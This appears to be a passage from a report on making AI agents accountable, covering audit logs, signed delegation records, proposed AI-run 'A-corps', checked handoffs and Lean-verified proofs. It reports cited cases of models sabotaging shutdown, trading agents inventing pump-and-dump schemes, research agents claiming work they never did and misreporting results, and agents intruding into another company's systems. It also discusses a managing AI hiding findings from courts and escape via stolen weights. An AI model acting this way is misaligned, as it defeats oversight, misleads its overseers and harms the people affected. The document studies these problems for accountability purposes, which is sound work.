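*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends provenance graphs, which record how data was produced, to cover AI agents, including their tool runs, prompts and responses. The graph links each model call to its prompt and response, and each tool run to the model calls that informed it.

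Souza and colleagues designed the system with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in mind. Sensors measure each layer as the printer lays it down, and a physics model predicts how different settings would affect the next one. An agent chooses which settings to use. Each choice influences the next, so a mistake on layer 2 could affect thousands of later layers. With the graph, a researcher can trace an odd choice back to the prompt and sensor readings behind it, or forward to every layer it affected. The live connection between the printer and the simulation was unfinished, so they demonstrated these searches on a workflow that imitated the real one. They did not measure how reliably people could use the graph to find faults.

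The payroll company could search forwards from A's weekend check to find all the other servers that C deleted on the same evidence, and restore them before anything else failed. Paying the staff their wages would not identify those servers.

### What an audit requires

A log can be very long and still not settle a dispute. Nian and colleagues call a system *auditable* if it keeps enough trustworthy evidence for someone to determine whether it followed the rules and who was responsible. They list five requirements:

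- *Action recoverability.* The record contains the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them.
- *Lifecycle coverage.* It includes failed attempts, retries, approvals and handoffs. An email that an agent sent normally looks the same as one it reworded after a policy check blocked the first version, unless the log shows the block.
- *Policy checkability.* A reader can determine from the record whether the system followed a given rule.
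- *Responsibility attribution.* The record connects each action to everyone and everything in the chain behind it.
- *Evidence integrity.* Something protects the record from changes. Nian and colleagues grade this from 0 for no protection, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to 3 for signed ones.

The third requirement means that if a rule depends on a field the log omits, nobody can tell from the log whether the system complied, however many other events it contains. Suppose the payroll company required a person to confirm every deletion. If its log had no field for confirmations, an auditor could not tell from it which deletions someone had confirmed.

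Nian and colleagues compared existing tools and research with these requirements and found that none met all five. The weakest areas were lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity. They also cite a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects that found 617 security weaknesses, 44% of them critical. Most involved tools that accepted whatever input the model gave them. The scan is only indirect evidence about logging, but a log is hard to trust if an attacker can control the system that writes it.

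They have more direct evidence that better logging is practical. A program called Aegis checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. However, it recorded only the immediate caller and the session, not the full chain of delegation. In the payroll case, it would have linked the deletion to C but not necessarily to A's weekend check or the manager's brief.

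Nian and colleagues also describe a way to recover some information when the logs are missing, by hiding a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. In tests with four to six agents, the method matched 82–87% of the text to the right agent, but it matched only 21–24% in a separate test with all agent identifiers removed. All this evidence comes from tools the researchers built themselves, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of any deployed system.

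Finding people to read what agents write is much harder than storing it, so storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At roughly four characters per token, everything that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents wrote comes to half a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

### When the work crosses companies

Suppose the payroll company had hired another firm's agent to check its servers. Each firm would have part of the trace and might blame the other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that as agents work across organisations, the available controls move beyond the deployer's reach.

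*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes two kinds of evidence for such disputes. The first is a signature on each output, which the firm's own software adds because the agent cannot be trusted with the key. The second is a record of each handoff, signed by both the firm that assigns the work and the firm that receives it. In an ordinary signed chain, only the receiving firm signs, so an attacker who steals its key can claim that any company hired it. A Merkle tree does not prevent this, but when both firms must sign, the attacker needs both keys. In a test on Amazon's cloud, checking both kinds of evidence took about 5 milliseconds on average.

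The signatures would show that the payroll company asked for the list and that the second firm supplied it, but not that the list was right.

Someone also has to make the two firms' logs fit together, with matching identifiers and parent steps that continue from one log to the other. Whoever runs the orchestrator is the sensible choice, because the orchestrator sends out the briefs and receives the results. That party should agree on the format with the other firm before work begins, since nobody can add a missing link later. Even then, each firm may be unwilling to show the other its full log. Nian and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how several parties could reach a joint verdict when none has the complete record.

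### A log cannot pay the wages

As critics can point out, even a perfect trace does not make anyone answerable. The payroll staff could read all eight entries and still be unpaid. Nian and colleagues argue that auditability is necessary for accountability but do not claim it is sufficient.

The gap between the two is partly organisational. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) observe in *Who Governs the Machine?* that companies rarely spell out who is accountable when agents pass tasks and credentials to one another. A company could apply Thompson's remedy by recording an employee's name beside each permission and standing rule in the log. Entry 7 would then lead to the manager who allowed C to delete servers, and entry 1 to the engineer who defined "unused". As with the administrator in the payroll case, the name is useful only if that person had real control.

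The objection holds if logs are offered as a substitute for liability, but the two make up for each other's weaknesses when used together. Liability gives a company a reason to pay the staff, and the logs help it find which rule to change. However, a company that expects lawsuits may prefer to keep poor records. Courts could counter this by assuming that any log a deployer should have kept but cannot produce would have counted against it.

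### Written reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a full log would include it. A might have written that the payroll server had been idle for 48 hours and was safe to remove. But this text may not reflect what actually led to the action, and a signature on it proves only that the model wrote it.

Readers can easily give an agent's own statements too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked AI models to cite evidence for their conclusions about each log and mark which citations rested on something other than the agent's own words. The models overestimated the share of citations that did by 18 to 55 percentage points.

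Supporters of logging can reply that a trace does not depend on the written reasoning. Entry 3 shows a two-day check, whatever A wrote about it. An investigator can treat the reasoning as a witness statement and compare it with the tool calls. This works well when the fault lies in a brief, a permission or a missing check. It works less well for deciding whether a model misreported something deliberately, because an honest mistake and a deliberate misreport can leave the same record of actions.

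### Private data in the log

A full trace of a customer-service agent would contain customers' messages, addresses and perhaps medical problems. It would also be an attractive target for thieves. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive fields, restricting who can read them and keeping only what an investigation would need. Chan and colleagues suggest showing different information to different people, so that a government authority might learn a user's identity while a business dealing with the agent would not.

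A company can also store each customer's message separately and put only its hash in the permanent log, adding random characters to the message before hashing it so that nobody can guess a short message from its hash. If the customer asks for the message to be erased, the company can delete it and still verify the hash chain, but nobody can then read what the instance was responding to.

Nian and colleagues concede that they have not established which privacy measures leave enough evidence for an audit. The answer depends largely on which rule the auditor is checking. An auditor of the payroll company needs server names, dates and permissions, but hardly any personal data. If an agent screens job applicants, their personal details may be the only evidence of whether it discriminated, so deleting those details to protect the applicants' privacy could leave them unable to prove discrimination.

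## The case for making lasting agents answerable

Liability and logs both work through people. A court can make the payroll company pay, and its managers can use a trace to find which rule to change, but neither affects the agents. Supporters of the third view expect this to matter more as agents work for longer with less supervision. They want courts to be able to sanction agents directly, which is possible only if the agents last long enough.

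In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues argue for both thin identity, which connects an AI's action to a person, and *thick identity*, which sorts AI entities into lasting agents with stable, coherent goals so that a court can penalise the right one. Their case for thick identity rests on three premises: people cannot fully control the agents they use, agents respond to incentives, and a penalty changes behaviour only if it falls on the entity whose goals it affects.

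### Control and incentives

The payroll failure is a weak example of the first premise, because a better rule would have prevented it. Suppose instead that A noticed the idle server was named "payroll" and listed it anyway, because it had been told to find the largest possible saving. Nobody at the company made that choice or could easily have predicted it. Someone would have had to check every server on the list to catch it, which is most of the work the company wanted to avoid.

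Arbel and colleagues trace such choices to the way developers build and run models. A model's goals come from its training data, the rewards developers use to shape its values, further training on problems with checkable answers, standing instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters while working. These influences often conflict, and nobody controls or observes them all. Training a model not to do something in one setting may not stop it from doing the same thing in another. Arbel and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which AI trading agents developed pump-and-dump schemes, which drive up a share's price before selling it, without being told to.

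To support the second premise, they point out that agents already adapt to obstacles and costs. An agent that cannot use one software tool looks for another, and an agent on slow hardware may move its work to the cloud. A likely fine would be another cost to adapt to. The agent would not have to be conscious or fear the fine to respond to it, since even *E. coli* bacteria move towards nutrients and away from toxins. They have built an online simulation for sceptics that shows how language models respond as legal incentives change.

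There is less evidence for this premise. A missing tool stops an agent immediately, but a fine comes months later, if at all. The risk of a fine can influence the agent beforehand only if its training or context makes that risk known. A simulation can show that a model weighs penalties when it is told about them, but not that an agent in the middle of a job would think of them unprompted.

### Anna and Betty

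To explain the third premise, Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame.

Suppose first that Betty does not care what happens to Anna. Punishing Anna then does not deter Betty, so a court has to tell the twins apart and punish the guilty one.

Suppose that twins Anna and Betty are each happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to whatever Betty does, and may give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. Even if the court identifies the guilty twin, punishing her alone will not work, because the other can carry on for both. The court has to treat the twins as a single agent and punish them both.

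The number of agents therefore depends on how goals are shared, and copies of a model could resemble either pair of twins. Some goals are *indexical*, meaning they count as achieved only if a particular agent achieves them. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. If C wants only to complete its own task, a penalty on A is irrelevant to C. If A, B and C all want the company's bill to fall, no matter which of them lowers it, a penalty has to affect something they all depend on.

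### Six obstacles

Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why it is hard to sort AIs by their goals:

- *Swarms.* An agent may start 17 copies of itself. They could be one agent or many, depending on how far they share beliefs and goals.
- *Cross-model work.* Models from several companies can cooperate on one job, so the maker's name does not show where one agent ends and another begins.
- *Gradual replacement.* An agent can receive new weights, then new instructions, then a new context, like a ship whose crew replaces every plank during a voyage. It is unclear when, if ever, it becomes a different agent. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents went through one such change when the company moved them to a further-trained model partway through the run.
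- *Rapid creation and destruction.* Some instances last for minutes and other agents for years, which makes it hard to find one rule that suits them all.
- *Copying.* A copy may take only the weights, or the instructions as well, or the entire conversation so far. If two copies keep different parts of the original, neither is clearly its successor.
- *Limits on observation.* Researchers cannot reliably read a model's goals from its weights, so they have to infer them from behaviour. Two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

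The last obstacle, establishing an agent's motive, remains even with a good log. The payroll trace would look the same whether A wanted to save the company money or merely to finish its list.

### The algorithmic corporation

To avoid these problems, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the *algorithmic corporation* or *A-corp*, which is owned by people and run by AIs. Like an ordinary company, it can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners must disclose who they are, and a change of ownership takes effect only when it is entered in a public record.

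An A-corp would act through digital signatures:

1. The owner gives a managing AI the A-corp's master key, a secret code that can authorize any action on its behalf.
2. The manager issues narrower tokens to other instances. One may inspect network settings but not change them, while another may approve purchases of up to $100.
3. A bank or supplier that receives a request checks the signature against a public registry. The registry can also show limits on what the holder may do.
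4. If the signature is valid, the law treats the action as the A-corp's own.

The tokens resemble those in Prakash's scheme, but the fourth step adds a legal consequence. An ordinary employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job. An A-corp could not use this defence, because the law would not recognise any separate agent inside it. The bank would also not need to work out whether Monday's instance was the same agent as Tuesday's.

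Suppose the payroll company had run its agents through an A-corp and C had deleted a customer's server. The customer could sue the A-corp and collect from its assets, but its owners would normally lose only what they had invested. If the company had invested $5,000 in it and the lost data was worth $200,000, the customer could be worse off than if the company itself were liable.

Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already pursue owners who underfund a company, use it to hide fraud or direct its wrongdoing. They want courts to readily pursue the owners of A-corps in such cases, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed. Meanwhile, limited liability would encourage people to register their agents.

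They do not expect encouragement to be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials beforehand, and a buyer of illegal goods may prefer a seller that nobody can trace. They want the law eventually to require agents that deal with the public to act through registered A-corps. Businesses would have to check the agents' credentials and could share liability if they failed to. Much of the technology exists, since web browsers already verify sites' certificates billions of times a day. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise organisations that govern themselves partly through software.

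### Why an A-corp might have coherent goals

A thousand instances can share a bank account and still have different goals, but Arbel and colleagues expect shared goals to emerge because every agent needs resources. Whatever its goal, an agent needs money, legal permissions and, above all, the computing power it runs on. These belong to the A-corp, so the AI that holds the master key has a strong reason to be careful about sharing it.

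In one example, an instance trying to book a flight to Istanbul manages an A-corp. Another instance of the same model, which wants the flight to go to Copenhagen, asks for authority. The manager might let it research cars to the airport and give it more to do if it proves reliable. The second instance might accept because it can do little without the A-corp's resources. Control would therefore tend to stay with instances that share the manager's goals, while others did limited work.

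Managers will sometimes trust the wrong instances, but Arbel and colleagues expect selection to deal with those cases. If two instances with rival goals both gain full control of an A-corp, each will try to spend its money before the other does, and the money will soon run out. The A-corps that survive will be those whose controlling instances have compatible goals.

They think competition shapes ordinary companies in this way, but many companies survive for years with departments that work against each other. Selection may also be slow, and a failing A-corp can harm its customers before it collapses. Selection favours whatever keeps an A-corp solvent, which could include breaking the law where courts rarely catch offenders.

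### The shutdown tests

Whether instances care about anything beyond their own run is partly an empirical question. Arbel and colleagues cite July 2025 tests by Palisade Research of whether models would interfere with attempts to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs.

The model o3 resisted less when the researchers asked it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of itself, though the other models tested did not show this effect. Telling models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again had a smaller effect, but it consistently increased resistance among models that had already shown some.

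Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. If so, a penalty that affects future copies might influence an instance that is about to end. But a dramatic sentence about never running again could also change a model's behaviour by suggesting that it was expected to resist. o3 is also several generations old, so the 79% figure is a poor guide to current models.

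In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown pose safety risks. Arbel and colleagues point out that this promise can reassure a model only if the model thinks its weights are what must survive. If its goals belong to one conversation or to a swarm, stored weights may not matter to it. Survival is more clearly defined for an A-corp, because the law specifies when a corporation exists. Individual instances might still care about their own survival.

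### Whether a swarm is an agent

The philosopher Christian List has long argued that some organisations are agents in their own right. In *Q&A*, an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), he gives three necessary conditions for agency: a system must have a representation of its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with its environment in pursuit of them. A suitably organised company or church can qualify, but a crowd moving through a public square does not, whatever patterns it forms.

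The payroll system arguably met all three conditions for one weekend. A's list represented the company's servers, the brief supplied a goal, and C could act on the list. The Navier–Stokes run is harder to classify because agents shared findings within their group, but some groups were trying to prove what others were trying to disprove. OpenAI's staff wanted the question settled either way, but that does not mean the swarm as a whole had that goal. A single group is a better candidate for a group agent than the whole swarm.

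A group can produce better answers than its members without being an agent, so good results alone do not establish group agency. Asked whether recent AI systems show early signs of group agency, List also discussed how combining many judgments can improve on individual ones. In the 1990s the political scientist Nicholas Miller took students' multiple-choice exams and constructed an imaginary student who always gave the class's most common answer. This student scored much higher than the class average, but it had no goals and took no actions.

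List's conditions also don't require an agent to last, and a court would need it to. A swarm could meet all three conditions and no longer exist a day later. List notes that when no individual can be blamed for what a corporation did, the corporation can still be made to pay, and a court can strip it of its assets. List then asks what the equivalent would be for an AI system. An A-corp would have assets for a court to take, and would still exist when the case was heard.

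### Argentina's proposal

In late May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would give legal status to companies run by AI (Gestión, 2026, *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica*). The bill would replace a 1972 companies law and add automated companies to the existing types (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). President Javier Milei argues that limited liability is a "precondition" for companies whose AIs make independent decisions (Pearson, 2026, *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI*).

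Reports conflict on how much human involvement the original bill required. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, July 2026) reported that the bill called for a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. But *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (iProfesional, 2026) reported that the original text did not require a responsible human.

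On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, said the government would strengthen the requirement. According to iProfesional, a natural or legal person would have to take responsibility for each automated company. A legal person can be another company, so an injured customer might still have to follow a chain of firms to find a human being. Opposition to the original plan was about this problem, and Senator Daniel Bensusán warned that if an AI company caused harm, nobody would answer for it (La Arena, *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA*, 2026).

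On 27 September, when the proposal was still a bill, ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' warnings that Argentina could become a "laboratory of artificial impunity". On 21 October, Franklin and Rachman still described the country as considering the idea.

Human shareholders are optional in the version Pearson describes, but Arbel and colleagues require an A-corp to have identifiable human owners, so that a victim has someone to pursue if the entity was underfunded or its owners were careless. Bullrich's change moves the Argentine bill closer to the A-corp design and to the view that the deployer should be responsible.

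### Critics of the idea

One objection is that this treats software too much like a person. Arbel and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who warned in 2015 against pretending that robots have "anything like intent". They reply that their argument concerns only behaviour. An agent asked to organise a poetry reading chooses a venue, invites guests and resolves scheduling clashes. Describing these as decisions made to reach a goal helps people predict what the agent will do, whether or not it has any experiences.

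Another legal scholar, Maarten Herbosch, argued in 2025 that AI agents were too limited and too dependent on people for legal personhood to have much appeal. Arbel and colleagues call this dated, citing rapid growth in the length of the tasks agents can complete. The thousand agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without human direction support that reply. But an agent can finish a long task without having goals that last beyond it, and the goal of an instance like A may be little more than its brief.

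A more serious worry is that an agent might behave well while it is weak, then break the rules once it expects to get away with it. Fines offer limited protection, because a court cannot take more than an A-corp owns. If the A-corp owns *W* and the chance that a court fines it for an offence is *p*, its expected loss is at most *pW*. For example, an A-corp with $10,000 and a 50% chance of being fined has an expected loss of at most $5,000. A purely calculating agent would still commit an offence worth more than that to its goals, unless it also stood to lose valuable future business.

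The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that, under Milei's plan, an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy might do anything to avoid it. In Pearson's summary, Salib and Goldstein respond by asking whether the AI should have a bank account. That would give the AI something to lose, but it does not help much when the account is nearly empty.

Arbel and colleagues also argue that an agent which escaped its A-corp would struggle to act. They compare a stolen copy of a model's weights to DNA in a test tube, because the weights can do nothing until someone runs them. Sellers of computing power would prefer registered customers, whose contracts they could enforce. This makes escape harder only if sellers check credentials and the agent cannot steal computing power. It also doesn't prevent an agent from causing a disaster while still registered.

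Another fear is that A-corps would gradually take economic power from people. The design's main safeguards are human ownership, public records and the state's ability to change what A-corps may do. But owners who leave every decision to a managing AI may have little practical control. Arbel and colleagues suggest that managers could reward other models by letting them spend some of the A-corp's resources on their own goals. An owner might reasonably object, and a society with many such companies would have to decide how much wealth to let AIs direct.

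Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, argued in 2018 that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mostly for crime. LoPucki also feared that such businesses would register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues answer that large economies could refuse unregistered agents access to their markets and to computing power. Argentina's bill makes LoPucki's fear less hypothetical, since one country could offer legal status on terms that others would reject.

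### Fining an A-corp after its instances have ended

Suppose the payroll company's agents had worked through an A-corp, and a court fined it six months after the deletion. A ended the weekend of the deletion, so the fine could have influenced it only as a threat, and only if A knew about the risk and had a goal that the fine would set back. If A's only goal was to return its list, the A-corp's later losses would not have mattered to it.

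Arbel and colleagues suggest that instances may develop goals centred on their A-corp, because A-corps whose instances had such goals would be more successful. They also suggest that developers could train whole A-corps instead of single models. Both are predictions. An A-corp that rents a commercial model uses the same weights as many other customers, and its bankruptcy would change those weights only if the developer used the failure in training.

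The fine is more likely to work through the managing AI. Its balance would fall, and it could learn why from the A-corp's records. It might then require 30 idle days and a second check before C deletes anything. This could work even if each manager lasted only an hour, provided the next one read the records and pursued the same goal. Continuity would then come from the account, the key and the files, much as a company can outlast all its staff.

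A person at the payroll company could also read about the fine and change the rules. The A-corp is most useful where a managing AI can spot problems that people would miss, such as an instance that saw the word "payroll" and ignored it. But a manager that is trying to protect the A-corp's money also has a reason to hide what it finds from the court. A separate process, which neither the manager nor its instances could alter, would therefore have to keep the log.

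## The case for checking the work instead of the worker

An A-corp gives courts something lasting to penalise. Supporters of the fourth view would rather test each result before anyone relies on it, so a lasting entity matters less. A shop that can test a banknote does not need to know the customer's history. Similarly, a company can use a new instance for every job if the job is narrow, the instance has few permissions and someone can check the result. Reputation helps mainly when buyers cannot inspect what they are buying. A company that checks results also doesn't have to decide where one agent ends and another begins, the problem behind most of the obstacles that Arbel and colleagues list.

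### Factored cognition and AI services

The idea is older than today's agent systems. In the late 2010s Ought, a non-profit research group, studied *factored cognition*, the theory that people or machines can do difficult reasoning by breaking it into small, mostly independent tasks. In one experiment, programmers took turns of about ten minutes on a puzzle, each with only the code and notes that earlier programmers had left. Ought wanted to know how much a chain of workers with no shared memory could achieve.

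Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* applied similar thinking to advanced AI. Drexler argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, rather than a single agent with lasting goals. He called this "Comprehensive AI Services". One service might design a bridge and another test the design, with neither having a history or ambitions of its own. Ought and Drexler were mainly interested in getting useful, safe work from AI, not in assigning blame, but if their approach works, a worker's identity matters much less.

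### A checked handoff

A careful version of this approach has five steps:

1. *Specification.* Before the work starts, someone writes down what the result must satisfy, in terms that others can test.
2. *Limited access.* The instance gets only the files and permissions it needs for the job.
3. *Tests.* Ordinary software runs every check that needs no judgement, such as whether a program runs or two totals agree.
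4. *Separate review.* A person or a fresh instance compares the result with the specification, using evidence that the worker did not supply.
5. *Acceptance or rejection.* The system passes the result on only if it succeeds at steps 3 and 4. The worker cannot overrule a rejection.

The payroll company had a weak version of most of these steps. It had a written rule, A could only read records, and B reviewed the list. Here is how the payroll server would have fared under the company's own checks and two that it lacked:

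| Check | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the server meet the 48-hour rule? | A's weekend readings | Pass |
| Does B object to it? | A's list | Pass |
| May C delete it? | C's permissions | Pass |
| Has it been idle for 35 days? | Full activity records | Fail |
| Does any scheduled job use it? | The company's job schedule | Fail |

Either of the last two checks would have stopped the deletion. Neither needs judgement, so ordinary software could run both just before C acts. The 35-day check covers at least one monthly pay run, but it would miss a server used only for the company's annual tax return. The company could guard against that by switching servers off for a long period before deleting them, so that anyone who still needed one could get it back.

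More checking against the original rule would not have helped, because A, B and C each did what their briefs required and the fault lay in the 48-hour rule. A check can't make up for a bad specification, so the people who write the specification and decide what counts as a pass have the most to explain when something goes wrong. The company also needs to test the whole job, because every piece can pass while the combined result fails. For example, it could do a trial pay run with all the listed servers switched off.

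### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics has the strongest check of this kind. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author writes out a theorem and every step of its proof. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the step. If any step is invalid, the kernel rejects the proof.

After one OpenAI model found the argument for the Navier–Stokes proof, a different model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, a Lean check "all but guarantees" that a proof is correct. Mathematicians can therefore trust the result without knowing which of the roughly 10,000 agents found which step, or whether some of them misled the others.

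People still have to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the one they care about. OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it, which is one of the outcomes that the official prize rules accept. Lean can list every assumption that a proof depends on, which addresses a mathematics blog commenter's worry that an author could hide a false assumption in a million lines of Lean. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, by the mathematicians' advisory group AGMAI (2026), recommends that laboratories also supply a "challenge file", which states the theorem separately so that a program can confirm that the proof establishes exactly that theorem. People then have to read only the statement and its definitions.

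### The dispute over credit

The Lean check could not settle who deserved credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year on related problems with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's Codex. They built on Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's method, which uses an outside force to make a flow break down. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), Buckmaster dates their main result on the Euler equations to 15 August and its Lean verification to 22 August. OpenAI's agents started work on 1 September.

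Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about this progress and pursued the same method. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that he also raised the possibility that private material from Codex played a role. OpenAI says it began after hearing a rumour that it only later connected to the pair, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its public release. It acknowledges that the pair came first on the version of the Euler problem with an outside force. It also said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

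The two sides' methods offer only limited evidence. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said its agents solved the Euler problem by entirely different means, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. The agents had a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found that method in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier work.

The Lean file could be the same whether or not the pair's data had contributed. To find out, an investigator would need dated prompts, staff messages and a record of what went into the model's training. Even a complete log of the agents' messages might not help, because anything the model had learned from the pair's data would already have been in its weights when the agents started. The dispute is about people and companies, and about data that may have reached the model before the agents existed, rather than about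 which agent deserves credit.

### Woit's proposal

The day after OpenAI's announcement, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argued in *A Modest Proposal* (2026) that mathematicians who use AI agents should follow the standards of experimental science and explain in detail how they got their result. In the Navier–Stokes case, that would mean disclosing which agents and training data OpenAI used, what prompts it gave the agents, and when. Others could then learn the method, and the disclosure would help resolve questions of priority. Journals could also treat a result from the prompt "solve problem X" differently from one that depended on original human insight.

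Several readers objected. One pointed out that a computer-checked proof is already easier to verify than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration reproducible. Woit replied that the purpose was to help mathematicians understand what these tools do and how to deal with them, rather than to ensure reproducibility. Another reader doubted that AI companies would comply, because mathematicians have so little leverage over them.

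AGMAI made similar recommendations three weeks later, after a survey that drew more than 600 replies. It wants laboratories to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also wants laboratories that release many results at once to report how many comparable problems the models failed to solve. A list of successes shows that those proofs are right, but nobody can tell how often the system succeeds without knowing how many attempts failed.

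AGMAI also describes a norm among mathematicians that a paper's authors should understand the argument, verify it and take full responsibility for it. A proof checker such as Lean can do only the verifying, and it cannot answer questions about the argument. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists new AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they are, starting with a later Euler proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that has both a Lean version and a human-readable one.

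OpenAI has since moved part of the way towards these recommendations. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which it published on 26 October, calls its AI-written manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) had already objected to an earlier release of over 700 files, because AGMAI's first request was that laboratories not test advanced problems on private models at all.

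### Work with no cheap check

Most work has no checker like Lean. A check is then worth running if it saves more than it costs. If *p* is the share of results that are bad, *d* the share of those that the check catches, and *L* the loss from each bad result, the check saves *pdL* per result on average. Suppose one listed server in 200 is still needed, deleting it would cost $20,000, and searching the activity records catches nine in ten of these mistakes. The search saves 0.005 × 0.9 × $20,000, or $90 per server, which is far more than it costs.

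For a research paper or a business strategy, it is hard even to estimate *d*. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. Navier–Stokes was an extremely hard problem, but its answer could be verified. An easier question can be less suitable for short-lived instances if nobody can tell a good answer from one that is only plausible.

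One of their main pieces of evidence is a test that two of them helped to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who had written those papers then graded the agents' versions and firmly rejected both. The agents had already sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a subagent. In dozens of rounds, those reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

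The reviews worked better than the rest of the process. At step 5 of a checked handoff, those rejections would have stopped the papers, but the people who asked the questions would still have had no answer. The test covered only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since surpassed. According to the team's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), its members spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong.

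A larger test came closer to a full checked handoff. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and say what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. Nine agents each attempted 15 of these projects. The agents received the specification, including rules of conduct, and had to submit their code and logs with the finished paper. A separate AI judge graded each submission against detailed questions.

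None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. In the most common failures, agents claimed work they had never done, reported numbers that contradicted the logs, or described methods that did not match the code. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 projects. The judge ran on the same model, so it may have missed faults it shared with that agent.

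These results give the fourth view some support. The judge rejected many papers that looked finished, and grading took about 63 hours, compared with 1,943 hours for the agents' work. But the grading time excludes the work of writing the specifications, for which scientists made 112 edits to AI-written drafts. The judge also needed the code and logs, because a paper alone may not reveal that an experiment was never run. For open-ended work, then, checking the result often means checking how the agents produced it, which requires the kind of records that supporters of the second view want.

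### Harm on the way to a correct result

Even a perfect check of the result can miss harm an agent does while producing it. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems during a test, and a grader who looked only at their answers could have missed the intrusion. If a laboratory used a mathematician's private data to help produce a proof, the mathematician would have a complaint even if the proof was valid.

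Limiting an instance's access prevents some of this harm, because it can't leak a file it can't open. A specification can also include rules of conduct, as Lee and colleagues' did, but then somebody has to check the log as well as the result. The check has to come before any action with lasting effects. Software can reject a faulty list as often as necessary, but it can't recall an email and may not be able to restore a deleted server.

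Suppose the payroll company adopts all these checks, and A's replacement produces a list on which every server is unused. The list passes every check, but to make it, the replacement uploaded the servers' files to an outside service for analysis, including one with the staff's bank details. When the bank details turn up for sale, the company has to find out which instance uploaded them, what else it sent, and whether other instances did the same.

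## Can a failure be traced to the instance that caused it?

If the company logs every tool call, it can quickly identify the instance that uploaded the bank details. Finding out what led to the upload is harder. The brief may have included an instruction to use the outside service, or an earlier instance may have wrongly listed that service as approved. In tests published in 2026, the best automated methods identified the responsible agent in roughly half to three-quarters of naturally occurring failures, and the exact step in a quarter to a half. People who read the same logs also often disagree about the cause.

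### The decisive error

Researchers usually look for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, define it formally. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ be the actual run, and τ(i,t) the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected. That action is a decisive error if

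Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

The root cause is the decisive error with the smallest t.

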